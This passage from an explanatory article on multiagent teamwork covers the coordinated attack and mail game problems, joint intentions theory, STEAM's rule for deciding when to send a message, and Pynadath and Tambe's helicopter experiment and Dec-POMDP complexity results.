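| Act | 2 × 9/19 − 2 × 10/19 = −2/19 |
| Wait | −2 × 9/19 = −18/19 |

Acting is better because waiting would leave Column to act alone if the message arrived. Step 3 of the mail game argument therefore fails, and the later steps do not follow.

In good conditions, this policy earns the team 1.6 on average. If Row acted only after hearing back from Column, the average would fall to 1.44, because Column would then be the one who might act alone.

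A team with a shared reward can still choose a bad policy. If Column always waits, Row should always wait too, so neither can improve on never acting by changing only its own policy. Planning in advance solves this because the designer can compare whole policies and choose the one that earns 1.6 over the one that earns 0.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In the first example with *c* = 60, an agent that saw the event should act if its partner is following the policy, since staying back would probably leave the partner alone. But the team would do better if neither agent ever acted. Checking each agent's choices separately would not reveal this.

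Advance planning would not be enough if the players had separate rewards, because Row could raise his own expected payoff by changing his part of the plan so that he waits after one message. The unravelling would then begin again. Lederman notes that the mail game has the same result whether the players choose before or after the messages.

### Common knowledge of rationality

Lederman thinks something has gone wrong in the original problems, even without a shared reward. He imagines generals who exchange seventeen messages, stay in camp, and then have to explain themselves to the Queen. People do not usually behave like this. In experiments with close variants of both problems, many participants act after a few messages, and Lederman sees no good reason to call them irrational.

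He blames the assumption that the players have common knowledge, or at least common belief, that they are rational. In his version of coordinated attack, a rational general attacks only if he believes that the other will. He also assumes that a general who attacks believes that he is attacking. The levels of belief then build up as follows:

1. If both generals are rational and attack, each believes that both are attacking.
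2. If each also believes that both are rational, each believes that the other believes that both are attacking.
3. Every further level of belief in their rationality adds another level of belief in the attack.

Common belief in rationality therefore leads to common belief in the attack, and the messages cannot produce that common belief. But Lederman proves that the conclusion does not follow if the generals have only finitely many levels of belief in each other's rationality.

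To show how this could happen, he supposes that the generals have never met. Each general thinks the other might be a fanatic who would attack whatever the consequences, or might suspect him of being one. They exchange notes saying that they will attack only if they believe the other will. The notes can give them two levels of belief in each other's rationality but not three. Both may then rationally attack without common belief that they are attacking.

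Lederman's model of the mail game works in the same way. One type of Row acts after a single message, even though he expects to lose by doing so. A rational Column who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of facing this type expects a payoff of 7/19 from acting after one message, so she acts. Other rational players, who think they may be facing this Column, can then sensibly act after two messages.

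Sixty percent is a lot of doubt, but with these payoffs a slight suspicion at every level would not stop the unravelling. For it to stop, some possible type of player must think the other is at least 37 percent likely to be irrational. The actual players need not have this doubt themselves, since Lederman can extend the model to give them any chosen number of levels of certainty about each other's rationality.

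Some evidence suggests that Lederman's diagnosis is right, since models in which people reason through only a few steps predict laboratory behaviour better than models with common knowledge of rationality. He acknowledges that this does not prove which assumption is false. He argues more firmly that at least one of the background assumptions of common knowledge must be false, and that the two problems do not show that everyday coordination requires common knowledge.

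Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, agrees that ordinary people may not have common knowledge but wants to keep the theories that use it. He takes these theories to describe ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind and whose behaviour does not predict ours. On this view, the mail game gives no reason to expect real people to wait.

The criticism does not undermine Halpern and Moses's theorems, because they do not depend on the generals being rational. The theorems assume a protocol that guarantees joint attack, and Lederman grants that this assumption may be reasonable for the systems Halpern and Moses study. Robots that must never act alone still need common knowledge that they are acting.

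Robots that run a program they all know also have little reason to suspect each other of being fanatics. Lederman would agree that they should wait in the mail game if they had separate rewards and common knowledge of rationality. But with a shared reward and a policy chosen in advance, they can act after the first message without doubting each other's rationality.

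## When to send a message instead of relying on observation

The computers in the mail game send their messages automatically and without penalty. Members of most real teams have to decide whether a message is worth sending when their teammates may already have observed the same thing. Under the strict rule of joint intentions theory, whoever learns that the team's goal is finished has a duty to make this a mutual belief.

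### Why teams need a duty to inform

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) introduces the theory with a convoy of two cars, in which the leader drives ahead until the follower knows the way home. The convoy can break up even if each driver intends to do their part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe this.

If the leader realizes that he doesn't know where the follower lives, nothing in this arrangement stops him from speeding away. If the follower recognizes a street, she can pull over to enjoy the view without telling him. Misunderstandings can break up the convoy even if neither happens. For example, the leader may make an odd turn, and the follower may conclude that he is lost and make other plans. Or the follower may have engine trouble but be afraid to stop, because the leader might think she now knows the way and drive on.

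To fix this, Levesque and colleagues start with one person's commitment to a goal *p*. The person believes that *p* is not yet true and wants it to become true. They keep wanting this until they believe that *p* is true, that it never will be, or that the reason for wanting it no longer holds.

Joint commitment can't be defined simply by replacing belief with mutual belief, so that a team keeps its goal until everyone mutually believes it is finished. If one member privately discovers that the goal is impossible, that member has to give it up. The team then no longer shares the goal, even though it does not yet mutually believe that the goal is impossible, so by this definition it was never jointly committed. Letting members drop the goal whenever mutual belief in it lapsed would be no better, because any doubt about a teammate would then dissolve the team.

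Levesque and colleagues solve this with a *weak goal*. A member has *p* as a weak goal in any of three cases:

- The member believes that *p* is not yet true and wants to achieve it.
- The member believes that *p* is true and wants to make this mutually believed.
- The member believes that *p* is impossible and wants to make this mutually believed.

Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), uses a version that adds a fourth case, in which *p* has become irrelevant because the reason for it no longer holds. A team then has a *joint persistent goal* if it meets three conditions:

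1. The members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that they all want it to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them has *p* as a weak goal.

The duty to inform follows from the third condition. A member who privately learns that the team has achieved *p* no longer fits the first case of the weak goal, so it must fit the second. Until the team mutually believes that *p* has been achieved, the member is committed to bringing about that belief instead of achieving *p*. A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to carry out an action together, with the members mutually believing throughout that they are doing so.

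This duty lets members keep working without constantly checking on each other. When the leader makes an odd turn, the follower can stay behind him because the leader would have signalled if he were lost. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) describes this as accepting some overhead in exchange for protection against failures and misunderstandings.

Tambe saw coordination fail without this protection in simulated helicopter companies piloted by software agents. In one run, the commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, so the company planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed.

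### When the duty requires no message

Team members must bring about mutual belief, and sending a message is only one way to do it. Levesque and colleagues expect members to communicate "unless there is co-presence to begin with". When the outcome is a public event, no member holds the news privately, so no message is needed. Pynadath and Tambe infer that the theory is meant for situations where some members can miss what happens.

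Pynadath and Tambe also set aside teams that can send messages without penalty. No plan is better for such a team than having every member report everything it observes at every step, because each member can then work out what it would have known under any plan with fewer reports and act as it would have under that plan. The choice between messages and observation is therefore difficult only when messages carry a penalty and members can miss the event.

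The duty may be impossible to fulfil over an unreliable channel. The coordinated attack problem shows that no number of messages can produce new mutual belief of this kind if every message may fail, so a member who took the duty literally would keep reporting forever. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that the members can always reach the correct mutual belief, but they mention that a team could avoid such problems by giving its commitment an expiry date. If the members' clocks agree perfectly, they don't need a message to know that the date has arrived.

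Pynadath and Tambe assume that every message arrives instantly and correctly, and that this is common knowledge. A single message is then enough to create mutual belief, so an agent only has to decide whether to send it.

### The Jennings rule

An agent can fulfil the duty by announcing the outcome every time. In *Towards a Cooperation Knowledge Level For Collaborative Problem Solving* (1992), Jennings applies this idea to three programs that diagnose faults in an electricity network. The first monitors the network, the second identifies the faulty equipment, and the third works out which area has lost power. If the first program discovers that the fault was brief and has already cleared but doesn't tell the others, they will waste effort diagnosing it.

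Jennings extends the duty to the team's plan as well as its goal. For example, the network may change so much during the diagnosis that the other programs' results will be wrong. The goal is still worthwhile, but the plan will not achieve it. The program that notices this must tell the others that the plan will fail and why, so they can decide whether to revise it or abandon it.

Pynadath and Tambe turn the approach of Jennings's later system, GRATE\*, into an exact rule. A member announces that the team has achieved its goal as soon as it is certain of this. Because the member is certain, its teammates can accept the announcement immediately. The rule doesn't account for the downside of sending a message or the chance that everyone already knows, so the escort always radios after destroying the radar.

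The Jennings rule takes almost no computation and makes silence informative. If the transport hears nothing, it knows the escort has not destroyed the radar. Suppose instead that the escort never uses its radio, the radar is equally likely to be standing or gone, and the transport has a 70 percent chance of seeing any explosion. A transport that sees nothing will still think there is a 23 percent chance that the radar is gone.

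### STEAM's inequality

Always announcing is expensive for a large team with many joint goals. Tambe's teams had up to sixteen simulated helicopters, and each stage of a mission could involve several joint goals. In hostile territory, radio messages can also put the team at risk. Tambe therefore gave the pilots a teamwork program called STEAM, which weighs the benefit of each message against its cost. It uses three numbers:

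- **τ** is the chance that some members notice the end of a joint goal and others do not.
- ***C*_mt** is the cost of that miscoordination.
- ***C*_c** is the cost of a message.

Let *B* be the team's reward for ending the goal together. If a member sends the message, everyone learns that the goal is over, and the team gets

*B* − *C*_c

If the member stays silent, the team gets *B* with probability 1 − τ and *B* − *C*_mt with probability τ. On average, that is

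*B* − τ · *C*_mt

Sending the message is therefore better when

τ · *C*_mt > *C*_c

STEAM itself rates these quantities only as low, medium or high. The numbers below are invented to illustrate three of Tambe's cases, with a message cost of 1:

| Event | τ | *C*_mt | τ · *C*_mt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company reaches a waypoint in clear weather | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | Stay silent |
| A pilot sees enemy tanks on the route | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Announce |
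| The company reaches a waypoint in poor visibility | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | Announce |

In clear weather, the pilots will probably all notice the waypoint, and little is lost if one misses it. The tanks are just as easy to see, but a pilot who misses them may fly into enemy fire. In poor visibility, pilots can misjudge how far they have flown, so even a waypoint is worth announcing.

Tambe also considers events that may or may not end the goal. A tank in the distance might force the company to change its route, or it might be harmless. Let δ be the probability that the event really ends the goal, and *C*_n the nuisance cost of a false alarm. A member should then announce that the goal is over only if

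δ · τ · *C*_mt > *C*_c + (1 − δ) · *C*_n

With the numbers for the tanks, a δ of 0.3 and a nuisance cost of 5, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 4.5, so the pilot should not announce that the goal is over. STEAM also lets the pilot report a possible threat, which has no nuisance cost but a smaller benefit.

STEAM applies a similar test at the start of a joint task. Team members confirm their commitment to each other only if the expected harm from starting without confirmation is greater than the burden of sending the messages. If the whole team has just finished a step together and only one next step is possible, a member can assume that its teammates are ready to take it.

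### Estimating τ from what teammates can see

STEAM's estimate of τ depends mainly on where the teammates are. STEAM assumes that they all have the same sensors, so anything visible to one is also visible to every teammate in the same place. The designers add information about radio channels. If everyone can hear an order from headquarters, for example, the commander has less reason to repeat it. Ioerger's belief database also infers what each teammate can see, but does not weigh the drawbacks of sending a message against the harm of a mistake.

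In one of Tambe's experiments, the company's members became able to hear messages that had previously gone only to their commander, and they sent fewer messages to each other. When visibility became poor, they sent more. A team that always announced sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as one that used STEAM's test to decide when to announce.

An agent that assumes its teammates see what it sees can set τ, the probability that at least one of them missed an event, too low. The assumption is correct if shared fog is the only reason agents miss explosions. But if each of ten agents independently misses 30 percent of explosions, an agent that has just seen an explosion should set τ at 96 percent.

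STEAM also treats a fact as commonly known whenever every member has noticed it, although this is only the first level of mutual belief. This is harmless if each helicopter only has to stop looking for the radar, but it matters if they must next enter a valley together, because one may hold back if it is unsure whether the others have noticed the radar. STEAM's inequality accounts for this risk only if the designers include it in their estimates of τ and *C*_mt.

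### The locally optimal rule

Pynadath and Tambe replaced STEAM's estimates with a calculation of how one message changes the team's expected reward. The calculation applies when a member first learns that the team has achieved its goal. It compares announcing this immediately with never announcing it, keeping everyone's policy otherwise the same. The member should send the message if the team's expected reward is at least as high as it would be with silence.

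Their Theorem 7 turns this comparison into a formula that an agent can compute. In compact form, the member should send the message if

Σₕ Pr(*h*) · [*V*_send(*h*) − *V*_silent(*h*)] ≥ expected cost of the message

Here *h* is a possible history of the world and of every member's observations, and Σₕ is the sum over all histories that fit what the sender has seen. Pr(*h*) is the probability of *h* given the sender's information. The two *V* terms are the team's expected rewards from its actions between now and the end of the mission, with and without the message. They exclude the cost of the message, which is on the right.

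The escort would apply the rule as follows:

1. It lists the histories that fit its own observations. The transport saw the explosion in some of them and missed it in others.
2. It works out how likely each history is.
3. For each history, it predicts the rest of the flight with and without the message. If the transport saw the explosion, the message makes no difference. If the transport missed it, staying silent leaves it flying slowly near the ground.
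4. It averages the differences in reward and compares the result with the cost of the message.

If sending a message uses no resources, the right side is zero and the member should send one. Otherwise, if every member is certain to see the outcome, the left side is zero and the member should stay silent.

Pynadath and Tambe call the rule *locally* optimal because it covers only one message from one sender at one moment. It leaves out the option of waiting to see whether the message is necessary, which might be a better policy.

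### The cost of the calculation

The number of histories and futures grows very quickly. Pynadath and Tambe put the computing time at

*O*((|*S*| · |Ω|)ᵀ)

where |*S*| is the number of possible states of the world, |Ω| is the number of combinations of observations that the team can receive in one step, and *T* is the number of time steps. With 10 states and 4 combinations, there are about 100 million sequences over 5 steps and about 10 million billion over 10 steps.

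This is too slow for most real problems, although it is exponentially faster than searching through every policy. The Jennings and STEAM rules take constant time because they don't search through histories or futures.

Each of STEAM's three numbers stands in for part of the full calculation:

| STEAM | What the full rule calculates |
|---|---|
| τ | The probability of every way in which members could be miscoordinated, given everything the sender has observed |
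| *C*_mt | The reward the team would lose in each possible future |
| *C*_c | The average cost of the message over all the states the team could be in |

An invented example shows what a single value of *C*_mt can leave out. Suppose the transport takes one minute per kilometre at normal height but two near the ground. The team loses 1 for each minute of delay and 2 for each message, and the transport has a 30 percent chance of missing the explosion.

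| Distance left | Delay if the transport misses it | Expected loss from silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 3 minutes | 0.9 | Stay silent |
| 6 km | 6 minutes | 1.8 | Stay silent |
| 9 km | 9 minutes | 2.7 | Send the message |

If the designer sets *C*_mt to 6 for the whole mission, STEAM never sends the message, which leaves the team 0.7 worse off on average when the transport has 9 km left. If the designer sets it to 9, STEAM always sends the message, even at 3 km, where it gives up 2 to avoid an expected loss of 0.9.

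STEAM is somewhat more flexible than this, because designers can set a different *C*_mt for each joint goal. Pynadath and Tambe also think its errors may be acceptable when an agent must decide quickly. Their formula supports the basic form of STEAM's inequality, which compares the expected cost of miscoordination with the cost of a message.

### What mutual belief is worth

Joint intentions theory obliges team members to establish mutual belief, whereas Pynadath and Tambe hold that they should do so only when the benefit justifies the communication. They argue that the Jennings rule of always announcing that the goal has been achieved is locally optimal only if the message is worth sending in every situation where a member could learn of the achievement.

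Tambe argues that staying silent does not necessarily violate joint intentions theory, because the theory requires a commitment to mutual belief, not to communication. This defence is reasonable when everyone has openly seen the event. It is less convincing when a member stays silent only because a mistake would do little harm. The team then accepts the risk that some members will never learn of the event, and the duty to inform them goes unfulfilled.

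The convoy suggests an argument for the duty. If the leader sometimes decides that a signal is not worth the effort, the follower can no longer take silence to mean that all is well, and the next odd turn may again make her wonder whether he is lost. The locally optimal rule leaves out this benefit of reliable announcements because it evaluates one message at a time and assumes that teammates' policies stay the same. Comparing complete policies would include the benefit, and might show that a team earns the most reward by always announcing, which would justify the duty.

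Treating messages as purchases also makes sense of sending them over an unreliable radio. If a message arrives with probability *r*, it prevents a fraction *r* of the expected loss from miscoordination, so it is worth sending when

*r* · τ · *C*_mt > *C*_c

In the helicopter example with 9 km left, a message that arrives 90 percent of the time reduces the team's expected loss by 2.43, which is more than the penalty of 2 for sending it. The escort should send it, even though a message that can get lost will not give the helicopters mutual belief.

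## The two-helicopter experiment

Pynadath and Tambe used a small model of the helicopters' flight to compare the rules for sending messages. They varied the transport's chance of seeing the explosion and the penalty for sending a message, and calculated how much reward the team would lose under each rule.

### The flight

The helicopters start together at position 0 and fly in a straight line to a destination ten positions away. The radar is at one of positions 1 to 8, all equally likely, and neither pilot knows which. The escort covers one position per time step. The transport flies at the same speed at normal height, but at half that speed close to the ground. The team loses the transport if it flies at normal height anywhere on the route while the radar is standing.

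The escort always detects the radar on reaching it, and can destroy it without slowing down. It can then send one message, that the radar is gone. The transport cannot send messages. Both pilots always see exactly where both helicopters are.

The team earns a fixed reward for each step that a helicopter spends at the destination, so it earns more if the helicopters arrive sooner. Each message reduces the team's reward by an amount between 0 and 1.

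Suppose the radar is at position 5. The escort reaches it at step 5 and fires. At step 6 the transport, still flying low, is at position 3. If it knows that the radar is gone, it climbs and arrives at step 13. If it never finds out, it flies low the whole way and arrives at step 20. Knowing saves seven steps. It saves nine if the radar is at position 1 but only five if the radar is at position 8, because the escort takes longer to reach a farther radar and the transport has less of the route left by then.

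### What the transport can see

The transport's chance of seeing the explosion is

λ · e^(−*d*(1 − λ))

where *d* is its distance from the radar and λ is the observability parameter, which runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the transport never sees the explosion, and at λ = 1 it always does, however far away it is. Between these extremes λ has two effects. It sets the highest possible chance, and it determines how quickly the chance falls with distance.

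| λ | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

λ is therefore not itself the detection probability. A setting of 0.7 sounds like good visibility, but the transport misses most explosions two positions away and nearly four-fifths of those four positions away.

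The transport has only one chance to see the explosion. If it misses that chance, it cannot notice the wreckage later. It never sees an explosion that did not happen, so it can safely climb once it has seen one.

### How the rules compared

Pynadath and Tambe tried every combination of λ and message cost from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, 121 settings in all. For each setting, they calculated the team's expected reward if the escort never sends the message, always sends it (the Jennings rule), follows STEAM's inequality, or follows the locally optimal rule. They ran STEAM with a low and a medium cost of miscoordination, and left out the high cost because STEAM did worse with it than with either of the others.

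The table shows how much reward the team loses compared with the locally optimal rule:

| Rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never announce | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always announce | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low setting | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium setting | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always announcing does worst when λ and the message cost are both 1, because the transport is certain to see the explosion and the team incurs the message cost unnecessarily. Never announcing does worst when both are 0, because the transport never sees the explosion and a message would be free. Jennings had found in his experiments that announcing reduces wasted effort. These results agree with his over much of the grid, but not where the message cost is high and the transport usually sees the explosion.

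Staying silent loses at most 0.700. At λ = 0, a free message would save the transport seven steps on average over the eight radar positions, so this loss is consistent with a reward of 0.1 for each step the transport spends at the destination.

An original recalculation with this reward gives all eight figures in the table. It assumes that *d* is the gap between the two helicopters just after the shot, that STEAM's low setting sends the message only when λ and the message cost are both below 0.5, and that the medium setting sends it whenever λ is below 0.5.

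On this reconstruction, STEAM's largest loss comes at λ = 0.5 with a free message. STEAM sends no message in that case, although the transport sees only about 15 percent of explosions on average. This silence is probably because STEAM's lowest cost rating is "low", so even a free message counts as having a low cost.

At the medium setting, STEAM also makes the opposite mistake of communicating too much. At λ = 0.4 and a message cost of 1, it announces every time, and the team loses about 0.37 compared with staying silent. Tambe had already seen signs of excessive communication in a more realistic simulation, where two teams completed a transport mission, one with only one or two messages and STEAM's with many more. When the transports arrived late, however, the quieter team failed and STEAM's did not. Pynadath and Tambe recreated the conditions of an earlier report of excessive communication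 and found that it was not an isolated case. STEAM tends to send too many messages whenever the transport is unlikely to see the explosion and the message cost is high.

STEAM's main weakness here is again that it does not account for how far the transport still has to fly. In the recalculation with λ = 0.3 and a message cost of 0.6, an escort following the locally optimal rule announces if the radar was at one of the first five positions and stays silent if it was at one of the last three. As the message cost rises, the locally optimal rule therefore moves gradually from always announcing to never announcing, while STEAM can only switch all at once.

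### Waiting one step

Under the locally optimal rule, the escort decides whether to send the message as soon as it has destroyed the radar. Pynadath and Tambe also searched every communication policy for the best one. When λ is high, the best policy is for the escort to wait one step, then send the message only if the transport is still flying low.

Suppose the radar was at position 5, λ is 0.8 and a message carries a penalty of 0.4. The transport has a 56 percent chance of missing the explosion. With a reward of 0.1 per step, the news is worth 0.7 if the transport hears it at once, and 0.6 if it hears a step later.

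| Escort's policy | Expected gain over silence |
|---|---|
| Announce at once | 0.56 × 0.7 − 0.4 = −0.01 |
| Wait, then announce if the transport is still low | 0.56 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.11 |

Announcing at once is slightly worse than silence because the escort incurs the message penalty even when the transport has seen the explosion. If it waits, it incurs the penalty only when the transport needs the news. But waiting loses a step, so it makes little sense when λ is low and the transport has almost certainly missed the explosion.

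The best policy outperformed the locally optimal rule by only 0.011 on average over the grid, with a standard deviation of 0.027 and a maximum of 0.120. Finding the best policy always took more than 150 minutes, while computing the locally optimal rule never took more than 5 seconds. Few designers would accept a search at least 1,800 times as long for a gain of that size, but the policy it found is simple enough to program by hand.

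### How a change of speed creates mutual belief

Waiting works because the escort can infer what the transport believes from its speed. The escort cannot see the transport's height directly, but it can compare the transport's last two positions. The transport was at normal height if it moved a full position and low if it moved half of one.

Pynadath and Tambe note that their model contains no explicit instructions for recognizing a teammate's plan. The search found the method because the escort observes the transport's position, and the transport's speed depends on what the transport knows.

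The change of speed also does more than inform the escort. With the radar at position 5, and a transport that saw the explosion, events unfold as follows:

1. At step 6, both pilots believe that the radar is gone. The escort cannot rule out that the transport missed the explosion, so they have no mutual belief.
2. The transport climbs. At step 7 it is at position 4, where a transport flying low would be at 3.5.
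3. Both pilots see this position, and it is common knowledge that they both see it. "The transport has just covered a full position" is therefore a public event.
4. The transport covers a full position only if it believes that the radar is gone, and it never has this belief falsely. The public event thus implies that the radar is gone and that the transport believes so.

The theorem about public events implies that the pilots mutually believe at step 7 that the radar is gone, even though neither has sent a message. The argument requires them to know each other's policies as well as each other's sensors. If the transport's pilot sometimes climbed because of impatience, the transport's speed would prove nothing.

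A transport that stays low is just as informative. The pilots then mutually believe that the transport has not learned that the radar is gone, which is exactly when the escort's message is useful.

### Reading beliefs from behaviour in a richer setting

Kaminka and Tambe (2011), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, apply the same idea to simulated helicopters with many possible plans. In one of their examples, a scout and two attackers flew to a way-point, where the attackers were supposed to land while the scout went ahead. One attacker's sensor failed, so it missed the way-point and flew on with the scout while the other attacker landed. None of the pilots noticed, although people watching the simulation usually spotted such failures quickly.

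Kaminka and Tambe's program compares a teammate's visible behaviour with a library of plans, each of which has conditions for starting and stopping. It then draws two kinds of conclusion:

- A teammate that is still carrying out a plan believes that none of the plan's stopping conditions hold.
- A teammate that has just begun a plan believes that the plan's starting conditions hold.

The attacker that flew on can use these rules to find its mistake. Its teammate has landed, which suggests that the teammate has begun the plan to wait at the way-point. A pilot starts that plan when it detects the way-point, so the teammate must believe that they have reached it. The attacker can adopt this belief and land, or raise the disagreement with its teammate.

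Behaviour is harder to interpret here than in the two-helicopter experiment, where the transport has only one reason to speed up. A helicopter on the ground might be waiting for the scout, or headquarters might have ordered it to halt. When several explanations fit, the program chooses the one that involves the least disagreement within the team and breaks ties at random.

In one test, the scout called the attackers forward, but its message never arrived. The program, running on the scout, wrongly concluded that headquarters had halted the attackers, but it correctly detected that they were not following the scout's plan. A rough conclusion like this would often be enough for an escort deciding whether to repeat a message, because the escort only needs to know that its teammate isn't acting on the news.

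Like the guards with hidden cameras, the two attackers would still lack mutual belief if the one on the ground didn't know the other was watching. This problem does not arise in the two-helicopter model because it is common knowledge that each pilot can see both positions.

### When the helicopters have mutual belief

Pynadath and Tambe describe the case below λ = 1 in two ways that seem to conflict. They write in the experiment's setup that there is a chance the helicopters will not reach mutual belief by observation alone, but in discussing the results they write that the helicopters will not reach it without communication.

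The first statement is natural if mutual belief means only that everyone believes the radar is gone. The escort always believes this after firing, and the transport believes it if it saw the explosion. At λ = 0.7 and a distance of 2, both believe it 38 percent of the time. The statement is also natural if mutual belief means common *p*-belief, which the helicopters have for *p* up to 0.38 if the transport saw the explosion.

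The second statement is true of full mutual belief just after the shot. The second level always fails at that point unless λ = 1, because the escort can't tell whether the transport saw the explosion. At λ = 1 the escort has no such doubt, and the pilots have mutual belief at once.

The second statement stops being true a step later, when the other helicopter can tell from the transport's speed whether the transport saw the explosion. Elsewhere in the paper, Pynadath and Tambe say that agents can create mutual belief through an informative action as well as a message. If a change of speed counts as communication, the statement remains true, but then the helicopters can communicate without the penalty for sending a message.

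The pilots could also work out from the escort's position that the radar is gone. The radar is never beyond position 8, and the escort destroys it when they meet, so the radar must be gone once the escort is at position 9. Both pilots can see where the escort is, so ideal reasoners who know the escort's policy would mutually believe this, even if the transport missed the explosion.

For a radar at one of the first seven positions and λ between 0 and 1, mutual belief without any message would develop like this:

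| Time | Everyone believes the radar is gone | Full mutual belief |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the shot | If the transport saw the explosion | Never |
| One step later, with the escort still short of position 9 | If the transport saw the explosion | If the transport saw the explosion |
| When the escort reaches position 9 | Always | Always |

The transport in the experiment does not use the escort's position in this way. Without a sighting or a message, it flies low to the end. If it climbed when the escort reached position 9, it would arrive at step 15 instead of step 20, and an immediate message would save it two steps on average instead of seven. With a reward of 0.1 per step, the team could then lose at most 0.2 on average by staying silent, compared with 0.7 in the results. Messages therefore look considerably more valuable in the experiment than they would be to a transport that reasoned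 from everything it could see.

This also affects what the experiment shows about joint intentions theory. In many settings, the locally optimal rule sends less than one message on average. Pynadath and Tambe conclude that attaining mutual belief is suboptimal in those settings, since the pilots must sometimes go without it. The results show that sending a message to attain mutual belief immediately can be a mistake, but not that the team should avoid mutual belief, because it can arise a step later from the transport's speed, without a message.

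### Limits of the experiment

The model has two helicopters, one radar and a single line of flight. The average losses also give equal weight to all 121 settings, including extremes such as free messages and a transport that can see nothing. A team that usually flies in clear weather and whose radio messages are costly should rely more on the results for settings like its own, where silence does better than always announcing, than on the averages.

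*Multiagent Teamwork*, the conference version of the paper, describes the experiment as isolating a single decision. Only one helicopter can communicate, and it has only one possible message. In the longer paper, Pynadath and Tambe expect the rules to rank in the same order when a team has many decisions to make, with the losses of the less flexible rules adding up. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. With several messages, for example, what the escort says about one event might change what the transport infers from the escort's silence about another.

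The model assumes that messages are error-free and that the pilots see each other's positions perfectly. If their position readings were off by half a position, the escort could not reliably tell a fast transport from a slow one after a single step, and the change of speed would no longer be a public event. The escort might have to watch for several steps, and each step it waited would reduce the value of its message.

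Both the locally optimal rule and the search for the best policy require the rewards, the probabilities and the teammates' policies. Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge that a designer may not have all of these, and suggest that programs could learn them from many trial runs. Learning this way is harder for the ad hoc teams in *The Role of Models and Communication in the Ad Hoc Multiagent Team* (Sarratt and Jhala, 2015), whose members know little or nothing about each other. An escort that had just met the transport could see it speed up without knowing whether the transport had seen the explosion or was taking a risk.

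## Planning from the observations a team has in common

Finding the best policy was slow even for the two helicopters, with one radar and one possible message. In a larger problem, how hard it is to plan depends heavily on whether the team members see the same things.

The standard model for such problems is the Dec-POMDP, whose synchronized time steps came up earlier. It consists of:

- the possible states of the world
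- the actions available to each agent
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions
- the observations each agent can receive
- the observation model, which gives the probability of each combination of observations
- a single reward function for the whole team

In a Dec-POMDP, each agent receives an observation at every step and chooses an action using its policy, which specifies an action for every possible history of its observations. Pynadath and Tambe's model adds messages and their costs, so a Dec-POMDP is the special case with no messages.

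An agent working alone can replace its history with a probability for each state of the world, but a team member can't, because it also has to predict its teammates' actions, which depend on observations it hasn't seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) identifies this as the reason team planning is much harder than planning for one agent.

### Four kinds of observability

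Pynadath and Tambe divide problems into four classes. Suppose two robots are looking for a target on a 10-by-10 grid:

| Class | What the observations reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual observability | Each agent's observation identifies the state | Both robots see the target's square |
| Collective observability | The agents' combined observations identify the state | One robot sees the row, the other the column |
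| Collective partial observability | Even the combined observations may leave doubt | The robots see the row and column through noisy sensors |
| Non-observability | The observations reveal nothing | Both robots have lost their sensors |

If one robot sees only the row and the other only the column, their pooled observations identify one square, but each robot alone still considers ten squares possible.

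Under individual observability, by contrast, each robot knows the square. If the observation model is common knowledge, the robots also have mutual belief about the square, as shown earlier.

### How hard it is to plan

Pynadath and Tambe asked how hard it is to decide whether any policy earns at least a given reward within a fixed number of steps:

| Messages | Individual observability | Collective observability | Collective partial observability | Non-observability |
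|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| General | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Free | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

"General" means that messages may have any cost. The four difficulty ratings are standard in computer science:

- For P-complete problems, computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model.
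- For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one.
- PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time.
- NEXP-complete problems are harder still, and computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time.

When every agent sees the state, the team can plan as if it were a single agent. The planner chooses the best combination of actions for each state, and each agent carries out its own part. Messages make no difference because every agent already knows the state.

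When the state can be determined only by combining all the agents' observations, planning for agents that can't exchange messages becomes NEXP-complete. Suppose two agents each receive one of two observations per step and have two possible actions. Over five steps, each agent can have 62 different observation histories. A policy chooses an action for each history, so each agent has 2⁶² possible policies, and the team has about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs of policies. If both agents always saw which of two states the world was in, the planner would need to evaluate only four pairs of actions for each state at each step, or 40 in all.

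Free communication removes the difference, because all the agents report what they have observed and the pooled observation becomes common to the team. If it identifies the state, planning is P-complete again. Otherwise, the team faces the same uncertainty as a single agent with imperfect sensors, and planning is PSPACE-complete.

Pynadath and Tambe conclude that designers gain much by adding sensors until the team's pooled observations identify the state. Their table supports this only when messages are free. Without messages, the planning problem stays NEXP-complete until each agent can identify the state from its own observations.

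A P-complete problem can also be too large to solve in practice. A world with 20 yes-or-no features already has more than a million states. Switching off every sensor lowers the difficulty from NEXP to NP, but the team would probably earn much less reward.

### What messages cannot add

Free messages let a team share the information it already has, but they cannot add to it. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that if two states produce the same joint observation, agents that only talk among themselves cannot tell them apart. Each message depends only on what the agents have observed and on earlier messages, so the conversation would be the same in both states. The team can therefore guarantee a correct action only if a single action is correct in every state that fits its joint observation.

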